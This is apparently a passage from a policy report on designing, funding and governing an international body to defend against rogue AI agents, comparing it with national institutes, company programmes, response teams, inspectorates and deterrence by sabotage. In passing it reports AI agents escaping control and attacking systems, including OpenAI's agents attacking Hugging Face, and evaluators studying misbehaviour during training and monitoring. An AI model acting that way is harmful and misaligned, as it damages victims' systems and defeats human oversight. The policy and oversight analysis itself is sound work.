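- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and expects to test the company's monitoring as well.
- Transluce spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
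- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people OpenAI has not approved in advance.

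The rules on publication are just as important. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He calls the four organisations credible and welcomes the work, but concludes that it falls short of employee-level access. The arrangement is still an improvement on June, when OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

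Having evaluators inside a company would help the defence body find out about dangerous models early, but both schemes depend on the company's continuing consent. The companies choose the evaluators, and neither scheme is meant to give outsiders material for building defensive tools. Foreign evaluators would also have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June along with Anthropic's foreign employees. The body could hire only Americans for this work and accept their summaries, but other governments might then doubt its findings.

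### Chinese developers and open-weight models

None of the announced schemes for embedded evaluators includes a Chinese developer. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models, but without the companies' involvement. AISI likewise did not need developers' involvement to test the open-weight models it examined.

Once the body has downloaded an open-weight model, no order to the developer can take it away. The body could keep several such models for searching software and reading logs, so that losing a closed model would interrupt its tests but not all of its work for hospitals. This protects its access only to models it has already downloaded, and developers can stop publishing weights at any time.

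The body would probably need Beijing's cooperation to get access to an unreleased Chinese model. In August 2020 China used export controls to restrict exports of recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. If Beijing considered a frontier model equally valuable, it could stop the developer from sharing it. The EU could demand access to a Chinese model on the EU market, but it could not easily do so for a model that the developer uses only in China.

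China might accept an arrangement that also opened American models to inspection. Each government could let the body test models made by that country's companies on computers inside the country, with local officials present and no weights leaving the building. The body would learn less than it would from having its own copies of the models, and either government could end the tests. But a government that ended them would lose the body's information about the other country's models, which might make both hesitate.

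### A model of the body's own

The surest way to avoid depending on a developer is to train one's own model. Several governments have reached the same conclusion. At the G7 summit, Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. In October, Narayan argued that Britain should develop more of the technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The defence body could also train its own model, though it would still need access to other developers' models.

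The body would also still depend on other countries for chips. The most advanced chips are designed in the United States, which controls their export. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in one evening, but a ban on new chips would take effect slowly, because the machines already in the body's data centre would keep running. The body would have perhaps a year or two to find another supplier before its model fell far behind.

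## What neutrality and adequate funding would require

Supporters want the defence body to be neutral and well funded. A body can be neutral in one respect and partisan in another. If it ran its own model on its own computers, it would be harder for a single government to switch off, but other governments might still see it as serving someone else's interests. The money it needs depends mostly on whether it trains frontier models.

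### Four senses of "neutral"

People who ask for a neutral body may mean any of these:

- Equal rules: the body applies the same tests and the same standard of proof to every developer.
- Shared control: no single state can direct the body's work or stop it.
- Independent supply: the body can keep working if any one supplier of models, money or computing power stops helping.
- Acceptance: the developers and states that the body watches regard its findings as fair, including the findings they dislike.

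Even if the body applied the same rules to every country, most of its investigations could concern American systems. If dangerous systems appeared in proportion to the shares of computing capacity in the 2025 blueprint, 20 investigations would concern about 15 American systems, three Chinese ones and one European one. A politician in Washington could easily present that as bias. The body could respond by publishing the number of investigations per unit of computing power, but it would need figures that many developers keep secret.

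An equal rule can also favor the country that is ahead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI capability and keep today's safe applications available. The halt would bind every country equally, but a country that was a year ahead when the halt began might stay a year ahead. The trailing country could then see even impartial inspectors as protecting the leader's advantage.

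Acceptance is the hardest of the four to judge in advance, because governments readily praise an organisation that has never found anything against them. It is only really tested when a state loses a case and has to decide whether to keep cooperating.

### When the accused is the funder, an outsider or the supplier

The body might have to act against a dangerous system from the country that pays the largest share of its budget. The United States was the largest funder of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, and paid about 22% of its budget in 2002. That year it demanded that the members remove the director-general, José Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there less than a year before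 the American invasion. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but the organisation had already replaced him.

No state had a veto in that vote, so the OPCW had shared control on paper. Its members also knew what would happen to the budget if the Americans left. A reserve would make such a threat weaker:

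**years covered = reserve, in years of spending / the funder's share of the budget**

A reserve equal to one year's spending would let the body go four years without a funder that pays a quarter of its budget, or two years without one that pays half. Governments dislike funding reserves that sit idle, so a young organisation would probably need a long time to save that much. The treaty could also protect the director by allowing removal only for stated misconduct, after an independent panel has examined the charge. Neither safeguard would help if a major funder is also the country that supplies the models and hosts the offices.

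If the system belongs to a non-member, the body has no right to enter the country or demand the developer's records, so it must rely on victims' logs and hosting companies. Its findings about non-members will therefore tend to be weaker than those about members. They may also be more tempting to publish, since non-members have no vote on the director's next term. In July 2026, the evidence on Hugging Face's side included the name of an OpenAI server. The body would not be applying equal rules if it named a Chinese company on such evidence but waited for transcripts before naming an American one.

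The body could set its standard of proof in advance and remove names from the evidence before reviewers see it. Reviewers might still guess the country, because working hours, languages and network addresses often hint at it. The accused state should also see the evidence and have a short time to reply before publication. It might use that time to destroy records, but a state with no chance to reply would have a good excuse for rejecting the result.

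In the last case, the body is investigating the company whose models it uses. METR's investigators were in this position when they had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of an attack in which that model had taken part. The company could also see the body's questions on its own servers, or withdraw the model halfway through an investigation.

A second opinion from another company's model would be cheap. If 1,300 transcripts contain three million tokens each, that model could read them all once for roughly $3,300, at the list price of AISI's long tests. People would then check the passages where the two models disagree and a random sample of the rest. For confidential material, the body could run an open-weight model on its own machines as the second reader. Using a second model would reduce the supplier's influence but not remove it, because two models with similar training may overlook the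 same things.

### Five designs compared

The institutions that people propose for AI distribute votes very differently:

| Design | Who votes | Who can block action | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | The founding governments, perhaps with independent board members | Any member under a consensus rule; in practice, whoever supplies the models | China, Russia and most poorer countries |
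| UN-linked agency | All 193 UN members | More than a third of those voting on important questions; any permanent member if the Security Council has to act | Taiwan, and the developers |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | A board of 35 states | About half the board; any permanent member once a case reaches the Security Council | States that do not join, and small states between their turns on the board |
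| Network of AI security institutes | Nobody formally; the institutes agree on joint work | Each institute for itself, and its government | China and most countries without an institute |
| Joint US–China arrangement | Two governments | Either of them | Everyone else |

Bengio's coalition would probably be the quickest to set up and the best at keeping secrets. But if the United States joined, one member would own most of the models and computing power, whatever the voting rules. If it stayed out, the coalition would need American permission to test American models, and that permission proved unreliable between June and October 2026. The coalition would also judge China without allowing it to join.

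A UN-linked agency would come closest to general acceptance, because states whose hospitals are among the victims would have a vote. Its funding could also be fairly balanced, because the United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. Keeping secrets would be much harder with 193 members. Taiwan's absence from the UN is a practical problem as well as a political one, because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips and would be a valuable source of information about who has them.

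The IAEA's voting rules are as relevant as the inspectors it is usually admired for. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the other members are elected for two years with attention to geography. Appointing the director-general requires two thirds of the board and the approval of the full membership. No state has a veto on the board. In February 2006, the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

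The IAEA could then do no more, because only the Council can impose sanctions. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA's inspectors, had exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues note, and inspections later confirmed it.

The IAEA is least neutral in its rules, which differ between states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have no such duty, though they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. An AI body with the same rules would have the right to inspect every country except those with the most dangerous models, the United States and China. It would still be useful if the next rogue system came from a smaller country, but it would have had no right to examine OpenAI's prototype.

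The OPCW is a better model in this respect, since all its members give up the same weapons. Any member can also request a surprise inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state has no vote, so it would need 31 allies on the council. No member has ever requested such an inspection, perhaps because an accusation has consequences for the accuser even when the rules favour it. Because an AI agent can move to another country in a day, it makes more sense to start inspections automatically and require a large majority to stop them than to seek agreement first.

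Majority voting can allow an international body to assign blame despite a powerful state's opposition, but the accused may still reject its findings. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following year the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible. The investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, but Syria and Russia rejected their conclusions.

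The network of AI security institutes has the advantage that it already exists. Nine countries and the EU founded it in 2024, and its members compare methods and run joint tests. But it has no treaty or common budget, and each institute belongs to a government. When the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from Britain's AISI, membership in the network gave Britain no right to object.

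Two governments could agree much faster than 193, and the United States and China have most of the systems that would concern a defence body. But agreements between two countries can be fragile, as the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow show. Under the latest of these, New START, a joint commission decided by consensus. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. According to Wasil and colleagues, President Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine, which was unrelated to the treaty's subject. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could end an AI arrangement in the same way, and countries with no seat would lose its protection too.

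The defence body would need different rules for different decisions. Its staff should be able to warn a hospital without asking any government. A technical panel could decide on attribution, with no votes for nationals of the accused state. Action on a country's computers would still require that country's consent or another legal basis. A commentary in IPS Journal cites the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve assessments by "consensus minus one", so the country under assessment cannot block the result alone. It could still do so with the support of one ally, so the rule works best in a group without close blocs.

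### The appeals of late 2026

The summer's incidents led to a series of appeals for international action. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), launched by the leaders of Norway and Finland on 21 September, was the most ambitious from governments. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

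The text defines none of those thresholds. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Russia did not sign either, so the call started without any permanent member of the Security Council. By November, 32 states and the Commission supported it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

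The letter that Bengio and Hinton signed on 13 October is narrower and more technical. It calls for an international standards body with an incident registry, and for organisations to "air-gap" models with hacking skills by default, which means cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks. The standards body would work out how to give such models more access safely. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. The standard would also apply to a defence body, because it would keep models of this kind. The defence body could follow the default when it rehearses attacks on a closed network, but not when it sends a model onto outside networks to pursue an escaped agent.

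Not everyone agreed that a new body was necessary. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient for risks from rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. That view is compatible with a containment standard, since engineers need standards too, but it gives less support to a body that prepares to fight AI systems.

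On 9 November Macron brought companies into the process. Leaders of eight countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, joined his meeting, as did the US Treasury Secretary and executives from seven companies. The meeting ended with the Paris Call, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating models and a public collection of results that are safe to publish. The evaluations would cover loss of control and cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse. Developers also promised to maintain ways of interrupting their systems, and governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm across borders.

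The signatories will also study a mechanism for international cooperation on serious incidents, which could in time give a defence body the reports it needs. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks means of enforcement.

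The Bridgetown summit on 23 November ended with a call for states to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. In his speech, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, shared terminology and credible independent oversight (WAM, 2026). Berliner Zeitung described the closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

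Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, came closest to asking for a power to stop an AI system. She wants any government that buys one to be able to switch it off, and the developer to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. But the switch would work only on a system that Barbados had bought, so it couldn't stop an agent that had broken in from elsewhere.

None of the four appeals contains a request for an international power to counter AI systems. A year earlier, more than 200 prominent people had asked for "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They meant an agreement that states would enforce, and Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that they had not specified the lines. Governments have been more willing to sign weaker texts. The February 2026 AI Impact Summit declaration, which stresses voluntary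 measures, got 88 endorsements, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*.

Governments might still accept a countering power despite this silence. Drafters of a short appeal leave out whatever might lose them signatures, and few officials had thought about escaped AI agents before July. But a campaign for a defence body would have to introduce the idea. It could build on the incident reports, common tests and verification that governments have already requested, all of which serve detection.

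### The American objection and China's position

The Trump administration dislikes global AI governance for several reasons. Its 2025 AI Action Plan supports cooperation among like-minded nations, but says too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

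Kratsios has a point, because developers know far more about frontier models than any international organisation does, and a body that imposed badly designed rules could delay useful defences. His argument also supports giving a defence body access and good staff, because without them it could not gain the understanding he asks for. The complaint about regulation applies less to a body that would find flaws and warn the owners of the affected systems, but have no power to license models.

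Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different argument after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He is probably right that defenders benefit from the strongest models, but he is wrong about where attacks come from, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An American lead also protects other countries only while Washington chooses to share it.

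China speaks more favourably of international institutions. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and it generally wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes state news agency Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, in which Xi asked that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. Beijing gives up little by supporting a UN-centred system while the companies with the most advanced models are American. Its position would be more convincing if it offered to let outsiders examine an unreleased Chinese model. According to Berliner Zeitung, Gill and Renata Dwan have pointed out that neither power supported earlier central safety initiatives.

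After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House's announcement gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

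On 10 November Bessent outlined a fuller programme of exchanges on testing advanced models before release, on human control, and on the direct channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. A working channel, which RAND's players also wanted, could help both sides establish quickly whether an attack was deliberate. But each government would decide what to report, and neither could check the other's account. A neutral technical team that both had agreed to admit could check those accounts.

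Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements after the talks. If the understanding holds, it could restrict a government wanting to send an autonomous hunter into another country's networks, because the target country might well regard that as a military act.

Competition has continued alongside the talks. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department moved on 16 November to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. A defence body with Chinese members might need an exemption before its staff could use American chips.

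### What the money could buy

Existing organisations provide a scale for "well funded". These figures are rounded, mostly from budgets for 2025, with approximate exchange rates:

| Organisation | Yearly budget | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | $90 million |
| OPCW | about €85 million | $100 million |
| IAEA, regular budget | a little over €400 million | $480 million |
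| CERN | about 1.2 billion Swiss francs | $1.5 billion |

The IAEA spends roughly €160 million of its regular budget on nuclear verification, about twice what AISI costs. Canada and Germany's award to LawZero, worth up to about $215 million in total, would fund an organisation of AISI's size for a little over two years.

Testing and running models is affordable at this scale. A programme of 100,000 attempts at AISI's price of $85 each would cost $8.5 million. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, an eight-chip server costs about $210,000 a year, and 100 such servers cost $21 million. Adding 200 specialists at $300,000 each, including offices and pensions, brings the total to just under $90 million. The salary is the weakest assumption, because leading companies pay their best researchers many times as much.

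Training is in another class. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the final training run of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had cost about $40 million in hardware use and energy, and that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing 2.4 times a year. If that growth continued:

**cost of a frontier training run = $40 million × 2.4^(years since March 2023)**

Extrapolating from past costs, a training run would cost about $860 million by September 2026, though companies keep the real figures secret. This estimate leaves out staff and failed attempts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released.

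With these numbers, each budget would buy roughly the following:

| Yearly budget | What it could pay for | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| $90–100 million, like AISI or the OPCW | Tests of frontier models, analysis of logs, warnings, searches for software flaws | Response teams in many countries, or a site secure enough for frontier weights |
| $480 million, like the IAEA | Four centres of that size in different regions, with about $120 million left for a secure site, emergency responders and software repairs | Training a frontier model |
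| $1.5 billion, like CERN | One frontier training run a year and a good testing programme | Most of the experiments that a successful run depends on |
| $5 billion or more | Research computing on the scale of OpenAI's in 2024 | Keeping up with what leading companies have spent since |

The regional centres would matter most to countries with few defences. Gill, citing the World Development Report 2026, told journalists that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams between them and low-income countries have six. A warning is of little use to a hospital if nobody nearby can act on it. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity-building with about $3 billion in initial pledges, which would pay for an organisation of AISI's size for 33 years. But he wants the money for broader purposes, and the Bridgetown declaration named no donors.

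Training costs also rise much faster than international budgets. The IAEA's budget has grown slowly for decades because its members resist increases. A body that could just afford the $860 million training run of September 2026 would need about $4.9 billion for that run's successor two years later. A fixed sum promised in the founding treaty could cover testing for many years but would be too small for training almost immediately. If Bengio's safe predictor has to be as capable as the agents it monitors, somebody will have to pay those rising costs or persuade a developer to share.

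The size of the budget also affects neutrality. If the 32 states and the European Commission that back the Norway–Finland call divided $90 million equally, each would pay about $2.7 million, and losing any one of them would hardly matter. If the budget were $5 billion, each would pay about $150 million a year. Moldova and Kenya could not afford that, so a few rich governments or companies would pay most of the budget, and any of them could threaten to withdraw its funding when an investigation threatened its interests.

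## Whether other arrangements could do the job

A defence body that costs $90 million a year or more would have to do something that existing arrangements cannot do, or cannot do as well for the same money. A good test is a release that nobody can undo. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a new model, and thousands of people download it. Three weeks later, a university laboratory finds that after a little further training the model can guide someone with ordinary computer skills through an attack on the systems that control electricity substations.

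Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that the developer loses control over how people use the model, and that attacks are difficult to trace back to it. People can still repair substations, look for intruders and prepare for blackouts.

### The case for a new body

The argument has four premises:

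- The danger crosses borders.
- National agencies and companies will spend too little on defending other people.
- Rival states will not trust a foreign agency or company to judge their systems.
- One shared body can do better.

Attacks on power grids cross borders easily, but each substation belongs to one utility, and only that utility's engineers can install a fix. A handful of manufacturers supply control equipment to utilities in dozens of countries, so a flaw in one country's substations is probably present in many others. Finding it once and telling everyone saves a lot of repeated work. This is a good reason to share findings, but a weaker reason to give an international body power over anyone's grid.

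Suppose it costs $30 million to find and fix the flaws in one widely used controller, and this prevents $10 million of damage in each of 20 countries. The work is worth $200 million, but no country would pay for it alone. In practice, one large country often pays because it has more to lose. If the United States would avoid $50 million of damage, for example, it gains even if it bears the whole cost, and the other 19 countries benefit for free. But whoever pays chooses what to repair, and a controller that only poor countries still use would probably come last.

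Distrust between rivals matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a Chinese laboratory and an American one can both download an open-weight model and run the same test without relying on each other's results. Independent testing doesn't help establish who carried out an attack, however, because much of the evidence may be secret. Governments might also reject a new body's findings, as Syria and Russia rejected those of the chemical weapons investigators.

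Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that one shared body would do better. It would take years to set up, need permission from the same developers, and compete with national agencies and companies for experts. Only a comparison with the alternatives can settle the question.

### National agencies that share their findings

AISI could download the model and confirm the laboratory's result within days, without needing anyone's permission. The British government could then warn its own utilities and pass the details to its allies, partly through the network of AI security institutes.

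Security agencies already cooperate like this on power grids. In February 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they linked to the Chinese state. They said it had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks so that China could disrupt them in a conflict. They also published instructions for finding the intruders. China's national computer virus centre called the story American disinformation. The instructions were useful to utilities anywhere, whoever was right, but the accusation convinced mainly those who already trusted the five governments.

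National agencies act quickly and have intelligence that an international body would lack. But their governments also carry out cyberattacks, so an agency that learns how to black out a rival's cities may be slow to publish the fix. The US National Security Agency kept the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue to itself for years.

### Companies that give defenders early access

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can fix their software before attackers have a similar model. Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*.

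In the first month Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. The figures for May come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and those for November from the current version of the dashboard, Anthropic (2026):

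| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of repaired flaws doubled, but the backlog still grew by about 18 flaws a day. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

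The true backlog is probably smaller than the table shows. Anthropic misses some repairs, and it sent many reports without an independent check, so some of the flaws may not be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says that the November total is lower than October's because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. The May total may contain duplicates too.

Anthropic's models had also produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed about 6,400 and confirmed 94% of those. Most of the candidates have not reached the people who could repair them, so Anthropic holds a stock of unrepaired flaws like the one that would make a defence body a target for thieves. Delay also wastes work. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found 18 cases in which maintainers had repaired a flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

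Anthropic publishes coded fingerprints of its findings. A defence body could use the same check to show how long it holds a flaw. Anthropic's list had 7,349 entries in November, and outsiders can't use it to check candidates that aren't on it. After the May update, Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISI's tests do not settle whether it does, because they measure how far a model gets in a long attack, which is a different skill.

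Glasswing was selective from the start, and its first group included few power and water companies. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in those industries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, names 14 of the countries: India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and eight European states. The list includes no country in Africa or Latin America, and neither China nor Russia. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. By June Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, though it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools.

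*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Daybreak, a programme in which security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco use OpenAI's models on behalf of their customers, who never get direct access to the models. One tier, Daybreak Blue, is for general defensive work, and the other, Daybreak Red, is for simulated attacks and is more closely supervised.

Daybreak also puts more effort into repairs. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company and its partners examined 65 open-source projects, found 1,885 possible flaws and wrote 661 fixes, 458 of which maintainers accepted. The accepted fixes equal about 24% of the findings, twice the share of reported flaws that maintainers have repaired under Anthropic's scheme. The two figures differ in what they measure, because OpenAI counts fixes that maintainers accepted and Anthropic counts fixes that they released.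 Still, volunteers plausibly respond sooner to a tested fix than to another bug report.

In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its AI cybersecurity tools for essential services, which often lack the money and staff to defend themselves, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes. Utilities from 40 American states and the District of Columbia met with OpenAI that week. Together they serve more than half the US population, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure reflects attendance at the meeting and gives little indication of how many are better protected. The programme starts in the United States and will later extend to partner countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to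 Essential Services*.

OpenAI has written that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", CyberScoop reports. This is a fair objection to a defence body that would ration access. But OpenAI makes much the same decision itself when it verifies applicants and reserves its strongest tools for some of them.

In the power-grid case, an American utility could have a frontier model searching its control software within days, and that model would probably be stronger than the attackers' open-weight model. A utility in Malawi might wait months, and the US government could stop the help altogether, as it did for foreign users in June. The $1 billion also takes the form of six months' access to OpenAI's own product, and a utility that comes to depend on it will have to pay afterwards.

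### Emergency response teams

Governments and large companies run computer emergency response teams, which collect reports of attacks, warn likely victims and help them recover. Their international association, founded in 1990, has members in more than 100 countries, including China. In April 2022 Ukraine's team worked with the Slovak security company ESET to stop an attack on a Ukrainian power company's substations. Neither had a frontier model or any authority to disable the attacker's computers.

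These teams would be well placed to pass on the warning about the open-weight model, because they know whom to call at each utility. But a low-income country may have no team to receive it. Low-income countries have six teams between them, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to World Bank figures in Head Topics. The bank counts about 25 low-income countries, so at least 19 have no team.

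Filling that gap would be cheap. If a small team costs $2 million a year, which is only a guess, teams for 20 countries would cost $40 million a year, less than half of AISI's budget. A donor who wanted to protect hospitals and power stations quickly might reasonably pay for these teams before founding anything new. Finding and keeping trained people would probably be harder than raising the money.

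The teams trust one another across borders because they share technical details and avoid accusations. But their association suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. A new body with a treaty would face the same political pressure, though it might resist it better.

### An inspectorate that cannot counter anything

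An inspectorate would examine developers and report what it found, and governments would decide what to do. Rivals might admit inspectors more readily if the inspectors had no tools for disabling anyone's systems.

Inspectors can discover what a government wants to hide. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency could not do anything about it, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The agency's findings did give other governments years of warning, but they failed to reach a lasting solution.

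In the power-grid case, an inspectorate would have been most useful before the company published the weights. Inspectors with the right to test the model, and rules that delayed publication until they had finished, might have prevented the problem. After publication, they could test the developer's next model but could not help the utilities. An inspectorate and a defence body therefore do different jobs. If states could create only one, the inspectorate might be the better choice, provided they accepted its rules, which the United States and China have so far not done.

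### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang rely on states' fear of one another. They expect that if one state's AI project seems likely to escape control or to give that state dominance, its rivals will disable it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

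Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of sabotage already deters the leading powers from seeking dominance through AI, and that it could delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations. No state would gamble on dominance if it expected to lose its project first. A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, and after that openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply through the internet. Bombing the data centre would be among the last steps. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear which acts will bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, so that nobody sabotages an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

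Critics, including researchers at RAND, objected in 2025 that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons to support the comparison. A missile launch is visible and everyone knows what it means, whereas a dangerous training run can look like an ordinary one. Suppose an intelligence service watches ten foreign projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance, and judges each correctly nine times in ten. On average, half of the projects it flags will be harmless. A state whose harmless project is sabotaged has a strong reason to retaliate.

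Sabotage may also achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Iran soon replaced them, and a developer with backups could likewise restart a training run. The threat might still work if rivals could repeat the attack cheaply, but no state has announced such a policy or tested it in public.

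Deterrence does not help the utilities in the power-grid case. The copies of the model are on thousands of private computers, and the people most likely to misuse them may not care about a threat to a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend other measures against terrorists, such as tracking chips and protecting weights from theft. Neither helps much once a company has given the weights away, because attackers need far fewer chips to run a model than to train one.

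A defence body could help keep such a standoff stable by inspecting projects that rivals suspect, but it could also make the standoff less stable. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. A body that made everyone's computers harder to break into would protect data centres too, unless its members told it to exclude them, which would be an unusual instruction for a defence organisation.

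### Making society harder to harm

The remaining alternative is to reduce the damage an attack can do, whoever or whatever is behind it. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. Being able to run the equipment without computers did more to protect the country that evening than any knowledge of the attackers could have.

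Utilities facing the open-weight model could keep such manual controls, practise using them, and store spare transformers, since large transformers can take two years or more to replace. Hospitals could test their generators. These measures don't require a frontier model or a finding about who is to blame, and they also help after a storm.

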